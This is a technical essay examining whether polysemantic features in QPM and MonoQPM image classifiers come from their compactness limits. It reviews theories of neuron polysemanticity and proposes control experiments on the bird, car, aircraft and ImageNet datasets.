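For the cumulative score, random similarities gave much of the benefit. With ResNet-34, they achieved about three quarters of the reduction that the human groups did. An equal penalty on everything except the first choice did slightly better than random similarities. Much of the improvement in cumulative sets therefore seems to come from protecting the first choice, regardless of what happens among the others.

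With THR, by contrast, random similarities made little difference at 90% coverage but roughly doubled the length of the sets at 95%, from 3.68 to 7.45 with ResNet-50. An improvement in THR is therefore better evidence that the groups are sensible. On ImageNet, this evidence favours MonoQPM, which lowered THR fuzziness from 9.73 to 9.33, while the clustering baseline raised it to 10.2 with two concepts per feature and 11.28 with three.

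It also means that APS fuzziness, the measure Norrenbrock and colleagues rely on most, is probably the less informative of the two. It is sensitive to the scores given to unlikely classes, so it is also easy to improve by other means.

In the MonoQPM paper's one partial control, Norrenbrock and colleagues described each picture by DINOv3's numbers for its small patches, weighted by where the feature was active. On CUB-2011, a dataset of bird pictures, this gave 2.73 concepts per feature, close to MonoQPM's 2.58. But APS fuzziness rose from 2.75 to 3.52, and THR fuzziness more than doubled, from 1.18 to 2.56. Splitting features into about the right number of groups is therefore not enough to improve predictions on this dataset.

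On CUBCars, the same variation lowered APS fuzziness from 3.82 to 2.92, about 80% of the improvement that MonoQPM achieved, and left THR fuzziness at 1.31. Perhaps these splits separated birds from cars well enough, even if they divided the birds badly. Using DINOv3's description of the whole picture lowered APS fuzziness slightly, to 3.70, and raised THR fuzziness to 1.64.

These results support the view that the groups have to match how the network represents the classes. But this requirement concerns the classes, and it would also hold for a feature that stands for only one concept.

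A random split would test only whether the groups matter, and the DINOv3 results already suggest that they do for the birds. It would be more informative to take the features that MonoQPM leaves whole and split them by class similarity. If the prediction sets shrank about as much as they do when the other features are split, the improvement would be little evidence of polysemanticity. If they shrank less, the case that the other features really mix concepts would be considerably stronger, provided that the classes in both kinds of feature were equally varied.

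Changing how the model decides which concept is present would also help. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that future work infer the concept from the network's internal activations instead of from the highest-scoring class. The true class could then keep its score even when the highest-scoring class was wrong. If the model inferred the concept using only the activations that contribute to the feature, splitting a feature that responds only to eyes should bring no benefit.

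## Whether the compactness limits cause the mixing

A QPM has to describe every class with a few features from a small shared set, so perhaps its features stand for several concepts only because there are so few of them. Norrenbrock and colleagues tested this in the MonoQPM paper by changing the limits and counting the concepts again. They base their claim that some polysemanticity is "always" an efficient solution on this experiment.

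### Results at different limits

Norrenbrock and colleagues trained ResNet-50 QPMs on CUB-2011, Stanford Cars, CUBCars and FGVC-Aircraft, varying both the total number of features and the number per class. For each dataset, they report the percentage of settings in which splitting helped. These percentages are all consistent with 16 settings per dataset (94%, for example, is 15 out of 16), which would make 192 QPMs with three training runs per setting. They describe the accuracy as good at every setting.

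MonoQPM found more than two concepts per feature on average at every setting. The average was generally higher when each feature served more classes, but how fast it rose depended on the dataset.

Splitting also reduced fuzziness in almost every setting. The table gives the average fuzziness after the split as a percentage of the unsplit QPM's, and the number of settings in which fuzziness fell, assuming 16 settings per dataset.

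| Dataset | Classes | APS fuzziness | Settings with lower APS fuzziness | THR fuzziness | Settings with lower THR fuzziness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-2011 | 200 | 77.7% | 16 | 92.4% | 14 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 80.7% | 16 | 93.3% | 15 |
| CUBCars | 396 | 74.3% | 16 | 89.1% | 16 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 | 76.8% | 16 | 96.0% | 15 |

The clustering baseline, with two concepts per feature, also lowered APS fuzziness in all 64 settings. But it lowered THR fuzziness in only 35 of them, including just one of the 16 aircraft settings. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that MonoQPM does better because it adapts the number of concepts to the setting.

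So the groups that MonoQPM finds are useful for prediction at nearly all the limits tested. But as with the standard limits, this doesn't show that the features themselves respond to several concepts.

### How loose the limits were

Even the loosest limits were fairly tight, because a QPM by definition has fewer features than classes, which means fewer than 200 features for the birds and fewer than 100 for the aircraft. The average number of classes per feature is therefore always larger than the number of features per class. If each class has five features, for example, the average feature is used for more than five classes.

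The counting method implies a slightly higher minimum number of classes per feature, because no feature reached MonoQPM's upper limit of half as many concepts as classes. A feature with two concepts must have had at least six classes, and one with three concepts at least eight. Since features averaged more than two concepts at every setting, they must have averaged more than six classes.

The experiment therefore provides no evidence about features that serve only two or three classes. With 1,000 features, each of the 200 bird species could have five detectors of its own, in which case no feature would mix concepts from different species. "Always" can only apply to the range in which features are still shared fairly widely.

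The two limits also have opposite effects on sharing. With 50 features and five per class, the average bird feature serves 20 species. Raising the total to 100 features lowers this to 10 species, while raising the number per class to ten instead increases it to 40. If sharing causes the mixing, then the limit on the total causes it, and the limit on features per class reduces it.

Relaxing the limit on features per class raised accuracy only slightly in the QPM paper. When Norrenbrock and colleagues allowed ten features per class with a ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 85.1% to 85.7% on the birds, from 91.8% to 92.1% on the cars and from 74.2% to 74.5% on ImageNet. The descriptions were twice as long, and if the trend in the MonoQPM paper holds, the features would also be more mixed.

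They found little reason to raise the total above 50 features either. Accuracy barely improved, and the quadratic program took much longer to solve. The features also became less general, and fewer pairs of classes had nearly identical descriptions, which are the easiest to compare.

This could mean that 50 features are enough for the QPM, or that they are enough only because each feature can stand for several concepts. To find out, we would need to know how the accuracy of a QPM with single-concept features changes with the number of features.

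### The evidence that sharing causes mixing

ImageNet best supports the view that the compactness limits cause the mixing. There, 100 varied classes share an average feature, and they can hardly have one visible property in common that most of the other 900 lack. ImageNet also has 4.93 concepts per feature, compared with 2.58 for the birds.

However, the number of classes per feature is five times as high on ImageNet, but the count is less than twice as high. ImageNet also has far more photographs, which makes it easier for MonoQPM to find additional concepts. The smaller datasets allow a closer comparison, since a feature is used for about twice as many classes on CUBCars as on either of the datasets it combines.

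| Network | CUB-2011 (20 classes per feature) | Stanford Cars (19.6) | CUBCars (39.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.58 | 2.38 | 2.64 |
| ResNet-34 | 2.41 | 2.07 | 2.74 |
| Inception-v3 | 3.58 | 4.05 | 2.48 |

With ResNet-50, twice as many classes per feature made almost no difference. The count rose moderately with ResNet-34 and fell sharply with Inception-v3.

These figures are strange if the counts measure how many concepts a feature stands for. With a ResNet-50, the first two columns show about 2.6 concepts for a feature that serves 20 bird classes and about 2.4 for one that serves 20 car classes. Birds and cars have almost nothing in common, so a CUBCars feature that serves both groups should have about five concepts, but the average is 2.64.

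One explanation is that birds and cars share a feature only when it stands for one concept from each group, about two in total. It's unclear why training on both datasets would make the bird half of a feature so much purer than a feature trained on birds alone.

MonoQPM places the photographs on a single axis, which is a more likely explanation for at least much of the difference. On CUBCars, the largest difference among a feature's classes is between birds and cars. An axis that captures this difference may miss smaller ones, such as the one between seabirds and sparrows. CUB-2011 has no cars, so the difference between seabirds and sparrows may be the largest there and show up on the axis.

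If so, MonoQPM tends to find the widest division among whatever classes it is given. This could keep the average above two at every setting, because even a short list of species usually contains two recognisable kinds.

The increase with the number of classes has a similar problem. A longer list of classes will usually contain more kinds of bird, and because MonoQPM doesn't use the feature's value directly, the count could rise even if the feature responded to the same thing in all of them. We would expect this trend if the limits caused the mixing, but the method might well produce it even if they didn't.

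### Why birds and cars share features

In CUBCars, we can look directly at which classes share a feature, so this evidence doesn't depend on the count. In the unsplit ResNet-50 QPMs, an average of 62% of the pairs of classes sharing a feature came from the same dataset. An assignment that ignored the difference between birds and cars would give about 50%, and complete separation would give 100%, so the separation was weak. It was even weaker for ResNet-34 (57%) and Inception-v3 (56%).

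A mixed feature of typical size cannot have a share much below 50%, so with an average of 62%, at most about 30% of the features could have served only birds or only cars. The rest must have served both. This estimate and the other calculations in this part are not from the MonoQPM paper.

The compactness limits cannot by themselves explain why birds and cars share features, because giving each group 25 features of its own would also have met them. There would still have been about 40 classes per feature, and each group would have had 53,130 possible sets of five features.

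Separate features for birds and cars would increase the overlap between bird species, though. Two bird species share about 0.5 features on average if every feature serves 20 birds and 20 cars, but about one if the birds have only 25 features. A bird and a car share about 0.5 features in the mixed arrangement and none in the separate one.

The total amount of sharing hardly changes, but it matters which classes share features. The classes most easily confused with a bird species are other bird species, and the log loss rises quickly as such a class shares more features with the true class. If each species were assigned five features at random from a pool of 50, about 95 of the 19,900 pairs of bird species would share three or more. With a pool of 25, about 750 pairs would.

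Sharing features between birds and cars therefore gives the network more ways to tell the birds apart, and it does little harm because the network rarely confuses a bird with a car. The same reasoning applies to gulls and sparrows within the bird dataset. This seems to be the best argument that mixed features are efficient under a limit on the total, since it explains why a feature might serve unrelated classes even when a more natural grouping exists.

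It is still unclear whether this advantage influences the actual assignment. The quadratic program forbids two classes from having the same five features, but it does not otherwise reward differences between descriptions. In the QPM paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues note that similar classes therefore end up with similar descriptions. So even if mixing birds and cars is efficient, something else must have led the program to mix them.

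### Mixtures already present in the dense model

The most likely reason is that many of the chosen features already responded to both birds and cars in the dense model. The program assigns features to classes according to their correlations. If a feature is on for 40 bird species and off for all other classes, its correlation with each car model is about −0.02. The program would therefore assign such a feature to a car model only if no better assignment were available.

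If the dense model had contained enough good features that responded only to birds or only to cars, we would expect the program to use mostly separate features for birds and cars. It didn't, which suggests that the chosen features already had at least a weak positive correlation with classes from both datasets.

This would be important because neither compactness limit applies to the dense model. The limits would at most determine which of its mixtures survive.

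But the correlations may have been very weak. Every class must have exactly five features, so a car model that correlates well with only three of the 50 still needs two more. The best remaining option might be a bird feature that is slightly higher for this car than for most other classes. Fine-tuning then has to make that feature respond strongly to the car, so it comes to stand for both the bird concept and the car. In that case, the mixing comes mainly from the rule that every class has the same number of features.

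One version of the QPM requires five features per class only on average, so no class has to be assigned a feature that fits it poorly. If cars and birds shared far fewer features when this version was trained on CUBCars, forced assignments would explain much of the mixing. Neither the QPM paper nor the MonoQPM paper reports this test.

There is some indirect evidence that features keep properties they had in the dense model. Norrenbrock and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each feature in the finished QPM and the other feature most similar to it. The average was 24.6% when the program penalized similar features and 33.5% when it did not, so the penalty still had an effect after fine-tuning, which took forty further passes through the training images.

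A mixture of concepts might survive in the same way, but similarity between features is a different property from the number of concepts in one feature. The two cases also used different assignments, which could explain part of the difference.

Comparing starting weights is a better test. The software library PyTorch provides two sets of ResNet-50 weights trained on ImageNet. Norrenbrock and colleagues use the older set because the features in the newer one are already specific to single classes. In the newer set, an average of 7.4% of a feature's activity falls on its most closely related class, compared with 0.6% in the older set. With the newer weights, a classifier can reach 66% accuracy on ImageNet using an average of 1.1 features per class.

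A feature that detects nearly a single class has little to mix. If a QPM started from the newer weights but kept the usual limits, the average feature would still have to be shared by 100 ImageNet classes, and fine-tuning would have to create most of that sharing. If the features ended up as mixed as those of the usual QPM, mixing inherited from the starting features would probably not be the main cause. If they were less mixed, the starting features would matter. The QPM and MonoQPM papers don't include this comparison.

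### The assignment rule

Even if the dense features were mixed, a different assignment rule might have removed the mixture. Suppose a dense feature responds to white plumage and headlights. If the program assigned it only to white birds, fine-tuning would lower its response to cars, because none of the classes using it would be a car. The feature could then end up standing for one concept.

The actual rule makes this unlikely, because it scores each class separately and so gives credit for the headlights as well.

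Norrenbrock and colleagues tried one other measure of how well a feature suits a class, the *area under the ROC curve*. This is the probability that a random photograph of the class has a higher feature value than a random photograph of another class. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 84.8% on the birds and 91.6% on the cars. But this measure also treats each class separately, so we can't infer from this result what would happen if the rule favoured classes with a shared meaning.

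In practice, the present rule favours similar classes to some extent, because they tend to activate the same dense features. Norrenbrock and colleagues took the 25 pairs of bird species that human annotations rated most similar and compared the annotated similarity with the overlap between the species' features. The overlap was 47.9% of the annotated similarity. Since the annotated similarity of these pairs is close to 1, they share a little over two of their five features on average, compared with about half a feature for an average pair of species.

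This preference is clear, but it covers only the closest relatives. A bird feature has to serve about 20 species, and the preference may extend to far fewer.

The program could include a reward for assigning similar classes to the same feature. For the birds, this would add one term for every combination of the 19,900 species pairs and 2,048 features, or about 41 million terms. That may be too many to handle, but including only the most similar pairs or grouping the species first might reduce the number enough.

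A much simpler solution for CUBCars would be to run the existing program twice on the same dense model, choosing 25 features for the birds and then 25 others for the cars, and to fine-tune the network on both datasets together.

### Comparisons that would separate the causes

Mixed features would appear at the standard limits whether the cause is the number of classes per feature, the mixtures in the dense model or the assignment rule. To separate these possible causes, an experiment has to change one and keep the others as constant as possible. The QPM and MonoQPM papers report none of the following comparisons.

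| Comparison | What stays the same | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Random lists of species given to MonoQPM | The trained network | Whether the count depends on the features |
| 250 features on ImageNet instead of 50 | The dataset and five features per class | The number of classes per feature |
| Separate bird and car features on CUBCars | Both compactness limits | The assignment rule |
| Dense features shuffled before fine-tuning | The limits and the assignment | Inherited mixtures |

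The random lists should come first, because they require no new training. MonoQPM could pick 20 bird species at random, whether or not they share a feature, and count their concepts in the usual way. If the average were again about 2.6, the count would be little evidence about the features, and the results at different limits would be little help in finding the cause of mixing. A much higher average would at least show that the species sharing a feature are more alike than random ones.

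With 250 features, the average ImageNet feature would serve 20 classes, the same as on the bird dataset. If the count then fell from 4.93 to about 2.6, the difference between the datasets would mostly come from classes sharing features. This would be difficult to test because the quadratic program is already slow for ImageNet with 50 features.

The CUBCars comparison is the most direct test of whether mixing is efficient. If separate bird and car features gave the same accuracy and log loss as the ordinary assignment, there would be no sign that mixing birds with cars helps. If separating them clearly raised the loss, spreading the birds over all 50 features probably does help. Neither result would show whether gulls and sparrows need to share features, because a feature used only for birds could still stand for several kinds of bird.

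Randomly shuffling the features would test whether their mixing is inherited from the dense features. The shuffle would happen before fine-tuning, once the program has chosen 50 features and decided which classes share each one. The same groups of classes would still share a feature, but that feature would start with no particular connection to them. Fine-tuning would probably need to run for longer. If the features still became as mixed as usual, mixtures in the individual dense features would not be needed to explain the result.

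MonoQPM couldn't measure this properly, because the lists of classes would be the same before and after the shuffle. Measuring it would require a method that identifies what contributes to each feature, such as the one Dreyer and colleagues used. On CUBCars, a simpler check would be to compare each chosen feature's average value on its birds and on its cars before fine-tuning. If the average was already high on both, fine-tuning didn't create the mixture.

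DINO-QPM may be the easiest model for this kind of experiment, because Zimmermann and colleagues train only a small network on top of DINOv2. One could keep the assignment, reset the small network to random values and train it again. This would take fairly little computation and would remove any mixtures the network had learned in the dense stage. Mixtures in DINOv2's outputs would remain, but the small network could learn to combine those outputs differently.

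## Explanations of mixed features in other networks

Ordinary networks, which have no compactness limits, also develop mixed features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives three examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in a ResNet-50, in the layer from which a QPM selects its features. One neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, and a third to hedge mazes and toy terriers.

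Researchers have explained neurons that stand for several concepts in different ways. In some explanations, mixing concepts gives a lower loss than keeping them apart. In others, mixing makes no difference to the loss or arises by chance from how training began. Most of these explanations come from small artificial models, where the researchers invent the data and so know every concept in advance. The conditions these explanations require may hold in the dense model's 2,048 features, in the finished QPM's 50, in both or in neither.

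### Storing more concepts than dimensions

The best-known explanation is superposition. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, a network compresses a list of concept values, f, into fewer numbers and then tries to restore it. Apart from weights that make some concepts count more than others, the loss is

L = ‖f − ReLU(WᵀWf + b)‖²

W is the table of weights that compresses the list, Wᵀ applies the same weights in reverse, and b is a list of constants. The loss adds up the squared errors for all concepts, so it rises when the network drops a concept or when the stored concepts interfere with each other.

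Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two concepts stored in one number. Suppose white plumage and a headlight each appear independently in a fraction p of the pictures. If the network stores only the plumage, it misses every headlight, and its average error is p. If it stores plumage as +1 and a headlight as −1, the decoder fails only when both are present and cancel out, so the average error is 2p². Storing both concepts therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. With p = 0.1, for example, the error falls from 0.1 to 0.02.

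In Elhage and colleagues' experiment, how many of five concepts a network stored in two numbers also depended on how rare the concepts were. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and when each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five.

Many of a QPM's concepts are probably rare enough for this, but its last layer couldn't use the opposite pair. A class that counted this feature would gain a point for plumage and lose one for a headlight, so the feature would be useless for describing cars. The toy decoder can use both concepts because it can reverse the feature's sign and then apply a ReLU. Shi and colleagues calculate that without the ReLU, even the best linear decoder explains only half of each concept's variance, however rare the concepts are. A QPM also has a nonlinear step, which turns scores into probabilities, but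 because its weights can only be 0 or 1, that step can't turn a negative feature value into evidence for a class.

The toy model can also produce a mixture that looks more like a QPM's. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for two concepts and one number, without the constants b. He found that when both concepts are important and common, both can get a weight of about 0.71, so the number rises for either concept and doesn't distinguish them. The network can then only restore each concept as the average of the two values. This average tends to be closer to the true values when both concepts are present, as they often are, than when only one is. A QPM seems to mix concepts under nearly the opposite condition, since a photograph of a white gull rarely also shows a sparrow's streaked back.

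### Dividing dimensions by importance

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked how a network should divide its dimensions among concepts of unequal importance. They defined the *capacity* of concept i as the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

C(i) = (w(i) · w(i))² / Σ (w(i) · w(j))²

Here w(i) is the concept's direction, and the sum runs over all concepts j, including i. A concept has a capacity of 1 if its direction is at right angles to all the others. Two equally strong concepts that share one dimension have a capacity of ½ each. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

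When capacity is divided among concepts in the best way, a little more capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for every concept that shares a dimension. A concept gets a full dimension if extra capacity for it would lower the loss by more than this amount, and none if it would lower the loss by less.

Scherlis and colleagues calculated the division for a model that has to output Σ v(i)·x(i)², where x(i) is the value of a concept and v(i) its importance. The concepts are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The expected squared error is

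L = (k − 1) · Σ (n(i) − v(i))² + 2 · Σ (w(i) · w(j))²

where n(i) is the squared length of w(i), and the second sum counts every pair of different concepts twice. The *kurtosis* k is the average of x(i)⁴, which is high when a concept is usually near zero and occasionally large. The first term measures how far the strength of each concept is from its importance, and the second measures interference.

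Suppose a network has one dimension for two concepts, each with an importance of 1 and a kurtosis of k. If the network represents one concept and ignores the other, the loss is k − 1. If it represents both equally, the lowest possible loss is 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). At k = 9, sharing the dimension lowers the loss from 8 to 3.2. A concept has this kurtosis if, for example, it is absent from eight pictures in nine and otherwise takes one of two opposite values equally often. At k = 2, sharing raises the loss from 1 to 1.33. The two losses are equal at k = 3, and Scherlis and colleagues show that at or below this value, each concept gets either a full dimension or none.

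Importance also affects the division of capacity. At k = 9, a concept that is twice as important as the other gets a capacity of 0.78, which leaves 0.22 for the other. If it is four times as important, it gets the whole dimension.

In one respect, this model is more like a QPM than Elhage and colleagues' model is. Its output is a sum, so it doesn't need to distinguish the concepts that contribute to that sum. Similarly, a shared feature in a QPM has to be high for all its classes, no matter what makes it high, and Norrenbrock and colleagues treat it as a logical OR of its concepts.

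The predicted division fits a QPM less well. It gives the least important concepts no capacity, but a QPM's feature can't easily ignore any of its classes, because training keeps raising the feature's activation on photographs of those classes. The most important concepts might still get features of their own. If so, removing a feature that MonoQPM doesn't split should raise the log loss more than removing one that it does.

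Scherlis and colleagues' calculation assumes that concepts appear independently, and more recent work has looked at what happens when they don't. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to rewrite another network's activity as a sum of a few parts. It attributes their mixed features to concepts that often appear together, whether or not the concepts are correlated. For example, two independent concepts that each appear in 90% of pictures appear together in 81%.

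This theory wouldn't predict the mixtures that MonoQPM finds, since hardly any photograph in CUBCars shows both a bird and a car. The superposition models fit better, because concepts that rarely appear together can share a dimension with little interference. But a QPM could also contain mixtures of concepts that often appear together, without MonoQPM detecting them. If a feature responded to white plumage and webbed feet, and the same species had both, the photographs showing these traits would probably form a single group.

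### Redundancy as protection against noise

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat a layer's activity as a code. They first calculate how many dimensions per concept an ideal code would need:

R = 1 − S + h(S)/H

S is the fraction of the time a concept is absent, h(S) is the information needed to say whether it is present, and H is the information in its value. With S = 0.9 and H = 16 bits, R is about 0.13, so one dimension could hold nearly eight concepts. The formula fits Elhage and colleagues' toy-model results well, except in ranges where the network learned more robust but less compact arrangements.

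Noise also favors mixed features. In a monosemantic code, losing a neuron means losing its concept. If several neurons carry each concept, the network can recover it from the remaining ones, but each neuron then responds to several concepts. Marshall and Kirchner use dropout as an example. If N layers each lose a fraction D of their neurons, a code without redundancy keeps (1 − D)^N of its capacity, while a code that corrects errors can keep about 1 − D. With ten layers and 10% dropout, the first keeps about 35% and the second can keep about 90%.

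They also trained image networks with different amounts of dropout and found signs that the codes were more redundant at higher dropout rates. These measurements describe whole layers, so we can't tell from them how many concepts a single neuron responded to.

This argument gives little reason to expect mixing in a QPM's final features. Fine-tuning applies 10% dropout to them, but only one layer follows, and with N = 1 the two capacities are the same. The assignment also provides redundancy, because a gull that loses one of its five features still has the other four, however many concepts each stands for. The penalty on similar features discourages the network from encoding the same concept in several features.

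### One active neuron at a time

The closest parallel to a QPM comes from an attempt to prevent superposition in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes several ways of making fewer neurons active at once, including training models with only one active neuron at a time. Such models have no superposition because a concept can't be spread over several neurons, but the researchers found that individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

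They report this outcome in words and explain it with a small example. A text contains exactly one of four equally common concepts, A, B, C or D, and each calls for a different next word. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and it assigns equal probability to each next word that the neuron's state leaves possible. The table compares the log loss with the squared error in the predicted probabilities.

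| The neuron is on for | Log loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Bricken and colleagues calculate the log loss for the last two rows, and the other values follow from the same assumptions. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gives the correct word a probability of 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise splits the probability equally among three words, so the loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for A and B, the model always splits the probability equally between two words, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron therefore has a lower log loss, although the squared error is the same for both.

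Bricken and colleagues also note that training on squared error doesn't necessarily favor mixed neurons. The toy models of Elhage and Scherlis use squared error, while a QPM uses the log loss, so the toy models' results about when mixed neurons are best may not carry over to a classifier.

The example resembles a QPM in that both use the log loss, both largely or entirely rule out superposition, and both have only one correct answer. By the same calculation, an on/off feature that marks 20 of 200 equally common bird species can lower the log loss by 0.33 on its own, while one that marks a single species can lower it by only 0.03.

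But that gain depends on the number of species, and it would be just as large if all 20 shared one visible property. The neuron in the example becomes polysemantic because A and B are assumed to have nothing in common. The example therefore explains why a feature should serve many classes, and why it should mix concepts if those classes have no concept in common, but it doesn't show how often that is true of bird species.

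The argument also applies only when the model has fewer neurons than concepts. If it had one neuron for each of the four concepts, the loss would be zero and mixing could not reduce it. So even when superposition is prevented, a model with too few neurons can still lower its loss by using the same neuron for several concepts.

The concepts must also be about equally common. Suppose A appears half the time and B, C and D one sixth of the time each. A neuron that is on only for A then gives a log loss of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for one that is on for A and B. A common enough concept should therefore get its own neuron even under the log loss, much as Scherlis and colleagues found for important concepts. This is another reason to doubt that mixed features *always* arise, although the classes in the bird dataset have similar numbers of photographs.

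### Different solutions with the same loss

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied networks with more neurons than concepts. Their data had 512 concepts, with about eight present at a time. The network received the concepts' values compressed into 64 numbers and was trained to restore all 512 using a layer of 1,024 neurons, minimising the squared error. The paper counts a neuron as monosemantic if more than 99.9% of its total response to the individual concepts comes from one of them.

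Networks trained with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, reached indistinguishable losses but had very different neurons. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 concepts had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and five had two. Jermyn and colleagues also reached highly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate they tried by starting training with a negative constant added to each neuron's input, which keeps weak inputs from activating it.

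Mixing neither raised nor lowered the loss in this task. But when the network had to calculate absolute differences between concept values, the more monosemantic solutions had a lower loss. Even the most monosemantic networks kept roughly 64 highly mixed neurons, which mainly adjusted the network's confidence in its output. Some mixing may be useful even when there are spare neurons.

A finished QPM probably has no spare features. If MonoQPM's counts are roughly right, the QPM's 50 features stand for more than a hundred concepts on the bird dataset. But the dense model has 2,048 features, which could be enough for the concepts in one bird dataset. A different training procedure might therefore give the quadratic program purer features to choose from, with little or no downside. PyTorch's two sets of ResNet-50 weights make this more plausible, because their features differ greatly in how specific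 they are to single classes.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* offers a different explanation, treating mixing as a change of axes, like the rotated arrangement of white plumage and a red eye. The change loses no information, and it is harmless if the next layer can rotate the axes back. Elhage and colleagues point out, however, that applying a ReLU to each neuron makes the neurons' own axes special, so a network isn't free to rotate them.

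A QPM's last layer can't rotate the features back either. In that arrangement, white plumage gives the two features the values 0.71 and 0.71, and a red eye gives them 0.71 and −0.71. A class can count feature 1, feature 2 or both, so white plumage adds 0.71, 0.71 or 1.41 to its score, and a red eye adds 0.71, −0.71 or 0. No class could score higher for a red eye than for white plumage, so this arrangement would be of little use.

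### Accidents at the start of training

Lecomte and colleagues report in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that random starting weights can put several concepts on one neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper also found that some kinds of regularisation or noise can keep the concepts there. The regularisation in this case is a penalty added to the loss that favours having few active neurons. Lecomte and colleagues showed this in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

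In summarising this result, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) emphasises the starting weights, while *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) emphasises sparse regularisation and noise.

Spare neurons make such accidental mixing less likely but don't rule it out. As a rough calculation, if each of 50 concepts is assigned at random to one of 50 neurons, about 13 neurons would end up with two or more concepts and about 18 would have none. With 2,048 neurons, we would expect less than one pair of those concepts to share a neuron. With 500 concepts in the same wider layer, about 61 pairs would share one.

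*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) cites Lecomte and colleagues for the point that mixing doesn't require a shortage of capacity. It also warns that measurements of mixing in language models can mislead, because a neuron that responds to one word can appear to mix concepts when the word has several meanings. Similarly, a QPM feature that responds to an eye can appear to mix gulls with sparrows.

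If a QPM feature mixes concepts by accident, the mixture most likely dates from the original ImageNet training, because the dense model starts from those weights. The QPM could then inherit the mixture when it selects its features. Chance has less influence during fine-tuning, because the assignment already determines which classes each feature has to respond to. It could still affect which property the feature uses for those classes, such as a gull's plumage or shape. DINO-QPM may be closer to the conditions that Lecomte and colleagues studied, because it penalises feature maps that are active over much of the image.

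Accidental mixtures should differ between networks that start from different random weights, while mixtures that lower the loss should recur more often. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the ImageNet training for each QPM, because otherwise every QPM would inherit the same accidental mixtures from pretraining.

### Which explanations apply to a QPM

| Explanation | Effect of mixing | Main conditions | Finished QPM |
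|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition (Elhage) | Stores more concepts | Rare concepts, nonlinear decoder | Mostly ruled out |
| Capacity (Scherlis) | Lowers squared error | Rare, independent concepts, too few dimensions | Applies in part |
| Redundancy (Marshall and Kirchner) | Protects against noise | Noise in several layers | Little reason to apply |
| One active neuron (Bricken) | Lowers log loss | Unrelated concepts, too few neurons | Applies if classes lack a common concept |
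| Equal-loss solutions (Jermyn) | Little or none | Spare neurons | No spare features |
| Accident (Lecomte) | None needed | Starting weights, regularisation or noise | Mainly inherited |

Only Bricken and colleagues' argument clearly predicts that fine-tuning a QPM will create mixed features. It supports calling these features efficient, but only when features are scarce and the classes that share one have no good concept in common. The other theories are more relevant to the dense model, where they could explain mixed features that the QPM later inherits. They differ on whether those features ever helped the network.

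Researchers could test these theories on QPMs more directly with an artificial dataset. They could draw 40 simple symbols and define each of 200 classes by a different set of five, so they would know every concept. A QPM with 50 features would have enough to give each symbol its own, but a QPM with 20 would not. If only the smaller model mixed symbols, a shortage of features would be the likely cause. If both did, the quadratic program or the dense model would probably be the cause, and retraining from new random weights would show whether the mixtures were accidental.

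## Accuracy after separating features in other networks

If mixed features were the best use of a network's limited size, replacing them with separate ones at the same size should lower accuracy. MonoQPM can't show such a drop, because splitting features never changes a QPM's top-ranked class. Researchers have separated features in other kinds of network in ways that could have lowered accuracy.

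The result depends partly on how network size is measured. An experiment can hold the number of connections fixed while the number of features grows, or the reverse, so accuracy may improve only because the network has more capacity.

### More neurons with the same number of weights

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) doubled or quadrupled the number of neurons in small classifiers without adding weights. They started with a dense network that had one layer of neurons between its inputs and outputs. Once it was nearly fully trained, they replaced each neuron with two or four copies and divided its inputs among them, so that no two copies of a neuron received the same input. The copies needed extra connections to the outputs, so they deleted the weights closest to zero until the network had as many weights as before. They then trained the split and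 unsplit networks for equally long.

Kong and colleagues began with a logic task in which they knew every concept. Each example has 32 inputs in eight groups of four, with each group counting as a concept. The correct answer is "yes" if at least one group has all four inputs on. A network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when each group's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% when the inputs were divided at random.

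The paper's data settings show that the unsplit network was large enough to classify every example correctly without any mixing. An input has a value between 3 and 3.5 when it is on and between 0 and 0.5 when it is off, so the inputs of a complete group add up to at least 12, and those of an incomplete group to at most 11. A neuron that adds up one group and subtracts 11 is positive only when that group is complete. Eight such neurons would get every example right, using 32 of the 256 weights between the inputs and the neurons.

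Training instead produced clear detectors for only four of the eight groups. Mixed features were not efficient in the strong sense in this task, and a shortage of neurons doesn't explain them either.

Kong and colleagues measured interference in three ways, using shorter training runs:

- *Capacity* is the fraction of a dimension that a concept gets, as Scherlis and colleagues defined it. With eight groups, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.87 when the groups stayed together and to 0.86 with random splits.
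- The average cosine similarity between neurons' weights fell from 0.29 to 0.15 and 0.17, respectively.
- The collision rate is the share of connections that two or more groups use. It was generally lower when the groups stayed together.

In experiments that varied the number of neurons, larger improvements in capacity and similarity went with larger gains in accuracy. But part of the fall in similarity is automatic, because two copies of the same neuron share no inputs and so have a similarity of zero.

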